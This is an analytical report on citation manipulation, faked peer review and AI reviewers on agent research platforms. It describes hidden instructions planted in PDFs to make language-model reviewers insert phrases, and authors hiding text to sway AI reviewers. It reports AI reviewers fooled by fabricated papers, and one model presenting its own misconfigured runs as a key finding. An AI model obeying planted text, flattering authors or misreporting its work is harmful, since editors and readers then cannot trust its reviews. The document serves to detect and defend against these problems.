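In *Sneaked references*, Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues (2023) documented citations that readers cannot see because they exist only in the metadata that a publisher registers with Crossref, which does not correct that metadata. The investigation started from an article with 107 citations but only 62 downloads. In three journals from one publisher, at least 5,978 of the 65,836 registered references (9%) did not appear in the articles.

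The researchers got that number by subtracting the length of an article's own reference list from the length of the registered one, which can seriously undercount false references. One article had seven references, and Dimensions held 13 for it. Subtraction gives six false references, but all 13 were false because none of them was in the article.

The same group's 2025 study of 80,205 such references in a single journal used better methods. The false references were spread over 2,782 Crossref records, about 29 in each, and the first clue was an article with 237 citations three months after publication. Besançon and colleagues compared the registered lists with the PDFs in two ways:

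- One method uses GROBID, a program that extracts the reference list from a PDF. It takes the last reference that GROBID found, locates it in the registered list, and treats everything after it as false.
- The other method skips the extraction and searches the full text of the PDF for each registered reference. It scores the closest match from 0 to 100 and treats a reference that scores below 60 as absent.

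The two methods gave different counts for 233 of 3,186 articles, or 7.3%. Most of the disagreements were small, and the totals differed by less than 1%. The full-text search seems to be more accurate, since the GROBID method had missed something in most of these cases.

This agreement probably overstates how well the GROBID method would work on other journals. The method assumes that the false references are at the end of the list, which was true in this journal but may not be in others. For about a third of the records, the researchers also had to apply a rule based on knowing that every false reference pointed to the same journal. An investigator starting on an unfamiliar journal wouldn't know this. Both methods also fail when a publisher registers only a DOI for each reference, because there is no text to match.

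Scaling up was much harder. The researchers went back to comparing list lengths, for 47 million documents, and found about 4.2 million whose PDFs seemed to have noticeably fewer references than Crossref listed. Most of these can't be taken as fraud, because GROBID skips some references and the comparison had overlooked those in supplementary files. The researchers couldn't identify the extra references because formatting was inconsistent and DOIs were missing. Some of the extra references were innocent errors. In a defunct dentistry journal, every registered list had exactly 155 entries and ended with the same leftover references, apparently because somebody kept pasting a new list over an old one.

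Even in the journal with 80,205 false references, the data alone did not show whether the cause was manipulation or a malfunction. Crossref asked the publisher, whose replies in November 2024 made clear that the false references were intentional. Crossref then began revoking the publisher's membership.

An agent that deposits a paper on Zenodo is in much the same position as that publisher, because the depositor can fill in the reference list separately from the document.

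### References to works that do not exist

In May 2026, Maxim Topaz and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* on an audit of fabricated references. It covered about 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), software looked up each reference's identifier and compared the record with the citation in the paper. If the two didn't match, it searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for the title, and it classed the reference as fabricated if none of them had it. The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

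The number of fake references rose from about 4 to about 57 per 10,000 papers. This rate is easy to misread as the number of papers with at least one fake reference, which was about 36 per 10,000 (one in 277) in early 2026. The same confusion may explain why two figures for the NeurIPS conference differ. *The Collaborative Exoskeleton of AI Science* put the affected share of accepted papers at about 2%, but *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), which uses the same investigation by GPTZero, counts 100 fabricated references in 53 of 4,841 papers. That is about 1% of papers, while dividing the number of references by the number of papers gives about 2%.

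The steep rise began in mid-2024, about when papers written with the first popular chatbots would have reached print. But Topaz and colleagues also named paper mills (companies that sell manuscripts), deliberate misconduct and changes in which journals PubMed Central indexes as possible causes. Their audit could not determine which was responsible, Practical Neurology reports.

The count has errors in both directions. The software's precision was 91%, so roughly one flagged reference in eleven may be real. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* also reports that the audit covered only references with a PubMed identifier and excluded the other 23%. An invented work has no identifier of its own, so many fakes were probably among the excluded references.

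In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a different method and reached much higher numbers. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, and measured how far the share of unmatched titles had risen above its level before language models became common. They estimate that these four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone. For PubMed Central, they estimate 8,140 in August 2025, about twice what the *Lancet* audit found in three years. The audit's figure is best taken as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' figure is a statistical excess, not a count of confirmed fakes, so it would include anything else that made titles harder to match after 2022. They have some evidence that AI is the main cause, because arXiv fields with more signs of AI writing also had more unmatched references (correlation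 0.44).

Most of the growth came from papers in which only a small part of the reference list was unmatched. This suggests that the cause is mostly negligence by authors who accept an AI's suggestions without checking, rather than forgery on a large scale by a few. Other safeguards caught few of the non-existent references. An estimated 78.8% of those in arXiv submissions got past the moderators, and 85.3% of those in a set of bioRxiv preprints remained in the published journal versions.

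A platform that takes entries from agents can check whether a cited work exists, whether the citation appears in the text, whether the work supports the claim, and whether the citing source is independent.

### Does the cited work exist?

Software can do most of this check, but it raises many false alarms. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five free tools on 104 references, of which 33 were faulty. The most sensitive tool, RefChecker, caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good references. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 good references but missed 15 faulty ones. Poor extraction from PDFs was one of the main causes of these errors, so a platform that asks for references in a structured file should do better.

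When fake references are rare, false alarms can far outnumber the fakes a tool catches. Zhao and colleagues put the rate of fakes on arXiv at 0.39%, or 39 in every 10,000 references. A tool with RefChecker's error rates would catch about 38 of those 39 but also flag about 5,000 real references. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of such tools, notes that the machine learning conference ICLR screened its 2026 submissions automatically and reported a significant rate of false positives. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) checked 464 candidate fakes from computing education papers by hand and confirmed only 30 as invented.

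The Agentic Journal of Political Science's rule that two failed lookups mean rejection could also reject honest papers. Zhao and colleagues' first automated pass failed to match 4.9% of references, most of them real works or non-academic sources. If the journal's lookup failed at the same rate and the misses were independent, an honest paper with 40 references would have a 59% chance of rejection. Cleaning up the titles and removing non-academic sources cut Zhao and colleagues' rate to 1.54%, which would lower the chance of rejection to 13%. That is still a high risk for honest authors, especially those who cite books or work in other languages. A failed lookup should lead to a request for a link or a copy of the work, with rejection only if the author can't supply one.

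Searching for references by title alone misses some fakes. One reference in *Testing Our Foundations* had a real title and the right conference, but every author was wrong. Comparing authors and year as well would catch it, but would also raise more false alarms over misspelled names.

Looking up references will probably become a less reliable check over time, because Google Scholar may list an invented work once several papers have cited it. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries have multiplied since 2024. Their procedure accepted titles that several papers had cited consistently, so it would have missed some of these. A lookup should therefore accept only a record that leads to a document. Even then, a forger can supply the document, as with the ghost-authored records on Zenodo.

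### Does the citation appear in the text?

If the platform has the paper's file, software can compare the registered reference list with the one in the file, then look for each entry in the main text. The comparison would catch sneaked references. The search would have caught all five papers that carried Ibrahim and colleagues' purchased citations.

A platform can avoid the first problem altogether by building the metadata from the document and refusing a separate reference list. Extracting references from a PDF is unreliable, as the GROBID results show, but an agent can easily supply a LaTeX or XML file from which software can read every citation exactly. This would be harder for human authors who use a word processor, so the platform might convert their files and ask them to confirm the list.

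The second comparison is easy to defeat, since a language model can write a plausible sentence around any reference. It is still worth running because it takes almost no effort and catches careless work. It requires the citing document, which may have disappeared. Indexes could periodically check that citing papers are still available and stop counting citations from those that are not. They would need to accept archived copies, or honest authors would lose citations whenever a small repository closed.

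### Does the work support the claim?

Zhao and colleagues consider real papers cited for claims they don't make more common than invented references, and much harder to detect.

Language models often cite sources that do not fully support their claims. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, in which between 50% and 90% of the answers from seven models were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's individual statements were unsupported. Those models are old, and current ones may do much better. But the same review describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who looked inside a model that retrieves documents before it answers. They found that whether the model attached a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. The presence of a citation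 is therefore weak evidence that the model used the cited work.

Software can help a person do this check but can't yet do it alone. *RefVerifier* (2026), a prototype for peer reviewers, found an open copy of 57.6% of the references it tested. It located the relevant passage in 98% of cases when searching abstracts, but in only 68% when searching full papers. If both rates held for the same references, the tool would find the right passage in the full text for about 39% of them, and a person would still have to judge whether it supports the claim. Better models won't remove paywalls, which are a large part of the problem.

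The operator can run part of the check before filing. *sciwrite-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) presents a tool that runs on the author's own computer with free databases and an open model. It checks that each reference exists, has the right details, has not been retracted and supports the claim. It also examines the cited papers' own references. Samsonau built it because a typical paper cites dozens of works and even a careful reviewer reads only a handful of them in full, a problem that applies to any platform.

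A platform could also require the agent to submit the passage it relies on with each citation. Software can confirm that the passage is in the source wherever it has access, and a reviewer can then compare the claim with the passage instead of reading the whole paper. Agents can do this easily if they have read the source. It would be tedious for people, so a platform might ask them to submit passages only for the citations that matter most to the argument. An agent could still quote a passage out of context, but the misuse would be much easier to see.

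### Is the citing source independent?

A citation can pass every other check and still come from the person who benefits. Software can group citations by author, account, journal and upload date, compute the concentration index for each researcher, and look for papers that share long runs of references. Ibrahim and colleagues examined the journal that had supplied most of their purchased citations, linking any two papers with a reference in common. They found 11 authors, across five clusters of papers, who had each received at least ten citations from each of several papers.

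Honest work also produces clusters of citations, because members of a small field often cite one another and an agent testing a series of related claims has good reason to cite its earlier reports. A platform should therefore count citations from the same operator separately instead of deleting them, so readers can decide how much weight to give them.

These checks depend on knowing which accounts share an operator. An operator with 50 agents on 50 accounts could have each agent cite a paper once, in a sentence where the citation fits. The paper would then appear to be cited by 50 independent sources, and its concentration index would be 1.

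## How has peer review been faked, and can agents review one another?

Human authors have faked peer review much as they have faked citations, by posing as other people. In most known cases, an author or an accomplice wrote a favourable review under another scientist's name. Each scheme got past a specific check, and agent platforms now rely on some of these checks.

### Authors who reviewed themselves

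Many journals ask authors to suggest reviewers, because editors often struggle to find experts in narrow fields. Hyung-In Moon, a medicinal-plant researcher in South Korea, suggested a mix of real scientists and pseudonyms, often with email addresses that went to him or his colleagues. Scientific American's *Scams Prompt Attempt to Plug Holes in Scientific Publishing System* describes how an editor caught him in 2012. The reviews were mostly favourable and ordinary, but they often arrived within 24 hours, very fast for a busy academic. Moon admitted writing many of them, and several journals from one publisher retracted 28 papers.

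The weak point was the reviewer login. The journal's software emailed an invitation to whatever address the author had supplied, and anyone who opened it could sign in under the suggested reviewer's name. Nobody had checked that the address belonged to that scientist.

A larger case came to light in May 2013, when an author told the editor of the *Journal of Vibration and Control* that two people claiming to be his reviewers had emailed him from Gmail accounts. The publisher, SAGE, wrote to the scientists whose names they had used, and one replied that he hadn't sent the email and didn't work in the field. About 20 SAGE staff took part in the 14-month investigation. They compared the wording of reviews, the reference lists and the turnaround times, which were sometimes only a few minutes. They found 130 suspicious accounts and traced the ring to Peter Chen, an engineer in Taiwan who had co-authored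 practically all of the papers. SAGE retracted 60 papers for rigged reviews, a citation ring or both. For most of them, the journal had used only reviewers the authors nominated.

The practice continued despite the publicity. BioMed Central retracted 43 papers in March 2015 over invented reviewers, possibly supplied by companies that sell the service. According to infoDOCKET's *Fake Peer Review Causes BioMed Central to Retract More Than 40 Articles* (2015), these retractions brought the total across publishers to about 170. Springer later retracted 107 papers from one journal, *Tumor Biology*. The papers' authors had paired the names of real experts with false email addresses. That batch brought Springer's own total to 450, according to Science-Based Medicine.

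Journals could stop asking authors to suggest reviewers, but editors in specialised fields would lose a useful source of names. Robert Lindsay, an editor of *Osteoporosis International*, often uses the suggestions to decide whom not to ask.

### Editors and reviewers who work together

In the largest case, the Wiley-owned publisher Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 papers in 2023, mostly from special issues. Guest editors run these issues and choose the reviewers, so a dishonest guest editor can send a paper to accomplices whose names and email addresses are real. Better email checks would have done little to prevent this. Hindawi's staff had begun to uncover the problem in 2022. They found reviews with duplicated text, a few people who wrote a great many reviews, and reviews that came back extremely quickly.

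Review mills rely on reviewers instead of editors. Their members send vague, nearly identical reports to many journals and tell authors to cite certain papers, often the members' own. Most authors comply, since adding a few references is easy and they want their papers accepted. M. Ángeles Oviedo-García of the University of Seville described one such mill in 2024, after comparing reports that journals had published alongside their papers. An editor who reads only one of these reports sees a bland but passable review. The copying shows only when someone compares many reports, so publishing reviews is a useful safeguard.

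Most of the clues in these cases would disappear if agents wrote the reviews. Speed and volume would no longer be suspicious, because an honest agent also finishes within minutes and can review hundreds of papers. Repeated wording would be easy to avoid, because a dishonest agent can word every report differently. Citation requests could still reveal a review mill, because the mill gains nothing unless the same authors keep benefiting. A platform could list the works that each reviewer asks authors to cite and look for names that recur.

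### Stolen names at AI conferences

*Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025) reports on 94 reviewer profiles with false identities. Staff at OpenReview, the nonprofit platform that handles reviewing for most of the top AI conferences, found them in investigations in early 2024 and April 2025. All 94 had email addresses that the platform had verified. Of those addresses, 92 were at reputable universities and two used the domains of defunct institutions. Editors had learned in 2014 to treat a free email account as a warning sign, but checking for one would have exposed almost none of these impostors.

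The scheme exploited the extra email addresses, or aliases, that many universities let members and visitors create. A dishonest researcher could create one that resembled a colleague's name. The researcher then signed up as that colleague, listing the colleague's real publications, and the conference confirmed that the colleague was qualified to review.

The impostor still had to be assigned their own paper. Conferences ask reviewers which papers they would like to review, then use software to match papers with reviewers' expertise. An impostor could request their own paper, or adjust the false profile or the paper's text until the two matched. Some researchers created several profiles to improve their chances.

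The Agentic Journal of Political Science is vulnerable to a simpler version of this. Operators choose their agents' topics, so an operator with a second account could give its agent the same topics as a paper they're about to submit. They wouldn't need to steal anyone's identity, because the journal doesn't ask reviewers for a publication record. Some conferences assign reviewers partly at random, which makes a reviewer less likely to get a particular paper, but this only helps when there are many honest reviewers.

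### AI reviews under human names

AI-written reviews are already common at conferences that expect human ones. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran a detector on all the public reviews for ICLR 2026. It classed 15,899 of them, or 21%, as fully AI-generated, and found some AI involvement in over half. Emi's company sells the detector, so it has an interest in the result. But it sensibly checked for false positives by running the detector on reviews from ICLR 2022, which predate ChatGPT, and the detector classed none of them as fully AI-generated.

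ICLR let reviewers use AI to fix spelling and grammar. Having AI write the whole review was potentially an ethics violation, because the reviewer would be presenting a model's opinion as their own and might be sharing a confidential paper. After the analysis came out, ICLR repeated that reviewers must disclose AI use and are responsible for what the model writes, and it announced penalties.

Scores in fully AI-generated reviews were also higher, averaging about 4.4 compared with 4.1 in human reviews, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). Emi attributes this to flattery by the models and concludes that reviewers had let AI judge the papers as well as write the reviews. That is plausible, but reviewers chose whether to use AI, and those who did may have been more lenient anyway or had different papers. A fairer test would compare human and AI reviews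 of the same paper.

ICML 2026 tried to enforce rules on reviewers' use of AI. Each reviewer worked under one of two policies, one that banned AI and another that allowed it for understanding the paper and polishing the review. According to ICML's *LLM Policy*, the organisers wanted to keep human assessment central and to respect authors who didn't want their papers fed to a language model. No reviewer who strongly preferred to use AI worked under the ban.

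*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers caught reviewers who broke the policy on LLM use. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and put an instruction in the PDF, invisible to human readers, telling any language model to include both in its review. Any given pair had less than a one in ten billion chance of being drawn. A person then checked every match. The organisers estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001.

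They found 795 violations by 506 reviewers. Many of these reviewers had submitted papers to the conference and were reviewing in return. The conference rejected 497 papers connected to 398 of them, about 2% of all submissions. This is a severe penalty for any co-authors who had no part in the reviews.

The 795 reviews were about 1% of the total, but the real rate of rule-breaking was certainly higher, because the total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use AI. The trap could also miss violations. It was public knowledge for most of the review period, and a reviewer could escape it by rewriting the output. In tests, most models followed the hidden instruction over 80% of the time, but not always. The figure can't be compared with the 21% at ICLR, where Emi was looking for any AI-written text under different rules.

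The trap would be pointless on a platform where every reviewer is an agent, and the penalty would deter less. ICML's reviewers could lose a paper they had spent months on if they reviewed carelessly, while an operator who can register another agent with one command has no comparable stake.

Emi also passes on an argument from the economist Alex Imas. Checking whether an AI review is any good takes about as much effort as reviewing the paper, so an editor short of time can't easily tell a careful AI review from a fluent, empty one. Since AI reviews are much easier to produce, they will tend to crowd out human ones. The argument is strongest for judgements about importance or method, and weaker for specific claims, such as that two numbers in the paper don't match, because an editor can check those quickly.

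### Fabricated papers and AI reviewers

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI reviewers could recognise papers with no research behind them. GPT-5 invented experimental results, drew figures from them and wrote complete machine learning papers. Three other OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) then scored each paper, and the panel accepted it if its average score was high enough.

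The researchers used 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025 to set two alternative pass marks. At the stricter mark, 7, the share of real papers that passed was closest to the conference's own acceptance rate of about 32%. The looser mark, 6.667, was the score above which a real paper had at least an even chance of acceptance by humans.

| How the paper misled | Accepted at 7 | Accepted at 6.667 | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
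|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed huge improvements | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Chose weak comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Added elaborate statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polished the presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Hid a gap in a proof | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| All five together | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

Even the least successful method did about as well at the stricter threshold as real papers do at ICLR. The most successful method, claiming extraordinary gains, was also the crudest. Such claims raised the scores, although they ought to make a reviewer suspicious.

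The reviewers' written comments were often better than their scores. When o3 raised a concern about integrity, it still gave an acceptance-level score in 26% to 52% of cases, depending on the method. For three of the six methods, o4-mini did so every time, but it raised so few concerns that this result rests on a handful of papers. A platform that uses only the scores would miss these warnings. Jiang and colleagues recommend not accepting a paper with an integrity flag unless a senior reviewer overrides the flag. This rule seems right and would be easy to implement.

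It wouldn't be enough, because the flags were unreliable. When the researchers told the models to look for fabrication while reviewing, o3 caught 82% of the fabricated papers but also flagged 45% of the real ones. GPT-4.1 flagged nothing. With that instruction, the panel's acceptance rate at the stricter threshold rose from 28% to 44%. Jiang and colleagues call this paradoxical, but half of the 100 papers in this test were real submissions and the acceptance rates combine real and fabricated papers, so some of the extra acceptances may have been correct.

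The experiment had no human reviewers, so it can't show that people would have done better with the same papers. The models are also more than a year old, and newer ones may be harder to fool. But the forger was fairly weak. It had no information about the reviewers and never revised a paper in response to a review, which aiXiv and AiraXiv both allow. The reviewers saw only the paper. Rerunning the code, as the Agentic Journal of Political Science says it does, would at least stop a forger that has no code.

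### The Agents4Science conference

Agents4Science, a one-day online conference in October 2025, was the first to have AI systems as both the main authors and the reviewers. Researchers at Stanford and the company Together AI organised it. It is separate from the similarly named social network at the University of Chicago. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each reviewed all 253 complete submissions and scored them from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went to a human expert, who didn't see the AI reviews. The organisers then accepted 48.

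All three models had the same instructions, which the organisers had tuned to match human scores on earlier ICLR papers, but their scores still differed widely. GPT-5's scores averaged 2.30, Claude's 3.0 and Gemini's 4.23. On the papers that experts also scored, GPT-5's scores differed from the experts' by 0.91 points on average, Claude's by 1.09 and Gemini's by 2.73, more than half the length of the scale.

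Gemini's leniency mattered because the cut-off used a plain average. A paper with a 3 from GPT-5, a 3 from Claude and a 6 from Gemini would average 4, enough to pass. Gemini's review described one paper as "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human expert suspected that its authors had either left experiments unfinished or reported only the good results. Subtracting each model's average before combining the scores would correct for general leniency, but not for a misjudgement of an individual paper.

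The reviewers also found real mistakes of a kind that a tired human reviewer can easily miss. In one submission, all three noticed that the abstract and the main text didn't match, and one pointed out that the paper named two different genes as its best predictor. In another review, the reviewer caught a statistic that was 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table.

Separate software searched the web for every reference and flagged at least one as possibly fabricated in more than half of the submissions. Authors sometimes hide text in a manuscript to sway AI reviewers. The conference scanned for such text and found it in two papers, neither of which was accepted. The experts read only papers that the models had rated highly, so nobody knows how many good papers the models rejected.

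### Do many weak reviews add up to a strong one?

The obvious remedy for unreliable reviewers is to use more of them. Suppose five reviewers each misjudge a paper with probability *p*, independently of one another. A majority is wrong when at least three of them err, which has probability

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

For *p* = 0.2 this is 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003, or about 6%, compared with 20% for a single reviewer. The improvement depends entirely on the assumption that the reviewers make mistakes independently. If all five make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time.

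Real panels are probably somewhere in between. In a simple model, all the reviewers share one verdict on a fraction *s* of papers and judge the rest independently. If *m* is the majority's error rate under full independence, the panel's error rate is

*sp* + (1 − *s*)*m*.

With *p* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.5, a panel of five reviewers is wrong about 13% of the time. With 25 reviewers, *m* falls to about 0.04%, but the panel is still wrong 10% of the time. Adding reviewers cannot push the error below *sp*. Once a panel has a few reviewers, finding ones who make different mistakes helps much more than adding more of the same kind.

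*BadScientist* contains a more formal version of the case for large panels. Jiang and colleagues prove that, for *M* independent reviewers, the chance of a wrong decision is at most

exp(−*Mγ*² / (2*σ*² + ⅔(*b* − *a*)*γ*)).

Here *γ* is the distance between the paper's expected score and the pass mark, *σ*² is the variance of a single review, and *a* and *b* are the ends of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 10 with *γ* = 1 and *σ*² = 1, the bound is 69% for three reviewers and about 2% for 30.

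But a panel's decision counts as "wrong" here only if it differs from the one its expected score would give, whether or not the expected score gives the correct decision. Averaging more reviewers' scores reduces the random part of their errors but not the part they share. If these models would on average give a fabricated paper an 8 when the pass mark is 7, adding reviewers makes its acceptance almost certain.

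A majority vote also increases the error rate when reviewers are wrong more often than right. If each of five independent reviewers accepts a convincing fabrication 60% of the time, the majority accepts it 68% of the time. The 20% in the first example may be a fair guess for honest but flawed papers, but *BadScientist* suggests it is too optimistic for papers designed to impress.

Little is yet known about how much AI reviewers' errors overlap. At Agents4Science, the scores of any two models had an average correlation of 0.48. *The AI Scientist* (2024), which describes an early system for automating research, found a correlation of only 0.14 between two human reviewers of the same ICLR 2022 paper. The 0.48 includes agreement when both models are right, so it doesn't measure the overlap in their errors. Measuring that requires papers with known flaws. A platform could slip some of these into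 the queue, record which reviewers missed which flaws, and estimate *p* and *s* from the results.

A fair amount of overlap is likely, because the models learn from similar text and many agents run on the same few models. Agents may also favour work like their own. Emi mentions an earlier study in which language models acting as judges often preferred their own output to human writing. At ICLR, papers with more AI-generated text received lower scores, but the two findings are compatible because many of the ICLR reviewers were people.

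Two agents could also make the same error of judgement. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of these tests, in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their word limit too low. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer, and GPT-6 Astra presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer running on the same model might well accept that explanation.

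### Counting positive reviews

If negative reviews don't count against a paper, a platform that accepts papers by counting positive reviews, as ClawReview does, also becomes more likely to accept a bad paper the longer it stays open for review. Suppose acceptance takes three positive reviews and each reviewer independently approves a bad paper 20% of the time. With five reviewers, the paper is accepted about 6% of the time, the same as in a majority vote. With 15 reviewers, it is accepted about 60% of the time, even though most of them reject it.

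This rule lets through more bad papers when the reviewers' mistakes are more independent. If all 15 reviewers made identical mistakes, the bad paper would get through only 20% of the time. Before anyone tries to improve the reviewers, the platform should change the rule by setting the number of reviews in advance, assigning the reviewers itself, and counting rejections.

A platform should also treat reviews from the same underlying model as close to a single opinion. This would be hard to enforce while platforms take the operator's word for which model an agent runs on. One operator could also be behind several reviews, in which case readers learn almost nothing from the count. Even without deception, ten approvals may contain only two or three separate judgements, so readers should see which models wrote the reviews and what each one checked.

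### Where AI review helps

AI review is useful for finding problems, and the AAAI-26 conference tried it on a large scale. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that the AI reviews cost less than $1 per paper and that OpenAI donated the computing credits. In 5,834 survey responses, authors, reviewers and organisers rated the AI reviews above human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The survey was optional and measured opinions, so it doesn't establish that the AI reviews were more accurate. But authors know their own papers well and can usually tell whether a criticism is valid.

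Human review is also imperfect. A correlation of 0.14 between two human reviewers means that acceptance at a big conference depends a great deal on luck. *The AI Scientist* argues that its reviewer, built on GPT-4o, was closer to the human consensus than people were to one another, because its scores had a correlation of 0.18 with the average human score. The comparison is unfair to the humans, because an average is less noisy than a single review. If four reviewers correlate with one another at 0.14, a fifth person like them would correlate with their average at about 0.23, slightly better than the early AI reviewer did.

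Agents can do even better when they can check something besides the text. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of mathematics, where software can verify a formal proof without a reviewer's opinion. It also cites a chemistry system whose developers found that GPT-4 couldn't reliably separate correct results from flawed ones when it judged its own output. A model may catch some slips by criticising its own work, but this isn't an independent check.

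Most research is harder to check than a formal proof but easier to check than a bare opinion, and how much a reviewer can check depends on what the authors supply. Ding and colleagues examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result. With those files, a reviewer agent could rerun an experiment and report any number that came out differently, and an editor could confirm the discrepancy without trusting the agent's judgement of the paper.

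## What do past floods of automated entries show?

A reviewer agent that reruns an experiment can expose a false paper, but it may never reach that paper if other agents file thousands more. Floods of automated entries have happened before, in science and elsewhere, for very different motives. Four questions help compare them: what the writer gained, how hard an entry was to file, how hard it was to check, and what stopped the flood.

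### Ghost authors on Zenodo

The 1,655 Zenodo records with ghost authors are the best-documented flood in the scientific record. To find them, Brzozowski and Chung first studied which names language models invent. They gave sets of 30 prompts asking for made-up experts to about 20 versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, and counted the names. When asked for a single expert, one Claude model from May 2025 used the name Elena Vasquez about two-thirds of the time. When asked for two people, it paired her with a Marcus Chen 23% of the time.

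The researchers then looked for papers by these invented people and noticed two journal titles in the results, *Journal of Functional Materials* and *Journal of Computer Engineering*. They searched Zenodo for the journals instead of the names. Searching for the names they already knew would have missed nearly all of the records, because Elena Vasquez appears on only 77 of them, less than 5%, and the other frequent names, such as Liam Chen with 74, don't match any naming pattern the researchers had found in the models.

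The search returned 1,661 records, of which six were real papers from a real journal with a similar name. The other 1,655 share three markers:

- Neither journal title has an exact match in Crossref, an ISSN of its own or a publisher.
- The claimed publication dates are years earlier than DataCite's own registration dates, which depositors can't edit.
- The field for related identifiers is empty, although authors who deposit a copy of a published paper normally use it to link to the publisher's version.

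The gap between the publication and upload dates is strong evidence of backdating only because the journals are fake. A researcher who uploads a genuine 2021 paper in 2026 produces the same gap, and Zenodo exists partly for such uploads. The empty field is the weakest marker, since it is optional and the search found only six legitimate records for comparison.

Both fake journals have working websites that offer PDFs under the same titles, claim real ISSNs, including one that belongs to a Chinese journal, and issue DOIs that lead nowhere. Nobody has identified the depositors, but they probably wanted the working DOIs that Zenodo supplied. Maiberg (2026) points out in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* that anyone with a free account can create a DOI on Zenodo, so filing was practically free.

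These records appeared at a rate of one or two a month through 2025, then jumped to 991 in March 2026 (about 32 a day) and 666 in April (about 22 a day). Brzozowski and Chung round this to 25 a day for sixty days. The two months add up to 1,657, just over the total, so one of the figures must be slightly wrong. The study doesn't report how many accounts were involved, so it is unclear whether a limit per account would have slowed the flood.

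The study covers only two journal titles, so the full number of such records on Zenodo could be much larger. Brzozowski and Chung claim only that they found nobody with the stated name in the stated field at the stated institution, and they concede that some of their ghosts may be real researchers. Real people are also called Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, so a platform that blocked the names would shut them out, and it would still let through most of the flood. The names also go out of date quickly. A later Claude model used Elena Vasquez in only 10% of answers, and Brzozowski told Maiberg that tracing text to a particular model by its names may soon stop working, because AI-generated pages are feeding the names back into every model's training data.

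Checking the records took little effort once someone thought to do it. Software can look up a claimed journal in Crossref and compare two dates in about a second, and it could ask the depositor for a link when the journal is missing. Neither Brzozowski and Chung nor Maiberg reports that Zenodo removed the records or did anything to end the flood.

### Statcheck's 50,000 comments

On 23 August 2016, according to Motherboard, Chris Hartgerink, a PhD student at Tilburg University, began flooding PubPeer, a site where people comment on published research. He had run a program called Statcheck on more than 50,000 psychology papers and was posting the results to improve the scientific record.

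Statcheck looks for statistics in psychology's standard format and recalculates the p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect. If a paper reports "t(28) = 2.20, p = .01", the program calculates a p-value of about .036 and flags the mismatch. In *688,112 statistical results*, Hartgerink describes searching 167,318 articles and finding usable results in 50,845 of them, with an average of about 13 or 14 results in each of those.

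Each of these papers was to get a comment, and its authors an email, even if the program found nothing wrong. Retraction Watch's *Here's why more than 50,000 psychology studies are about to have PubPeer entries* cites earlier research suggesting that about half of psychology papers contain at least one such error, and one in eight contains an error that affects a conclusion. At that rate, around 25,000 of the comments would have reported no problem. The psychologist Dorothy Bishop was irritated to get an email about a discussion of her paper, only to find a comment reporting zero errors. Hartgerink replied that reviewing papers after publication should include endorsing sound ones.

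The German Psychological Society made the objections formal in October with its statement *Statcheck scans full-text articles for statistical errors and publishes the results* (2016). It complained that Statcheck had screened papers without their authors' knowledge and that authors could neither verify the results nor respond before they were published. It also said that false alarms were hard to get removed from PubPeer, and that someone's reputation had already been harmed by the time they were. The society wanted researchers to stop using Statcheck until its error rates were clear.

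Schmidt (2016), in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, showed that Statcheck can't handle corrected p-values, which gave a specific reason to expect false alarms. Researchers who run many tests often adjust their p-values upwards to allow for chance results but leave the other statistics unchanged, so the numbers no longer match. A commenter on the Retraction Watch article noted the perverse result that Statcheck flagged papers for making a necessary correction and cleared papers that had left it out.

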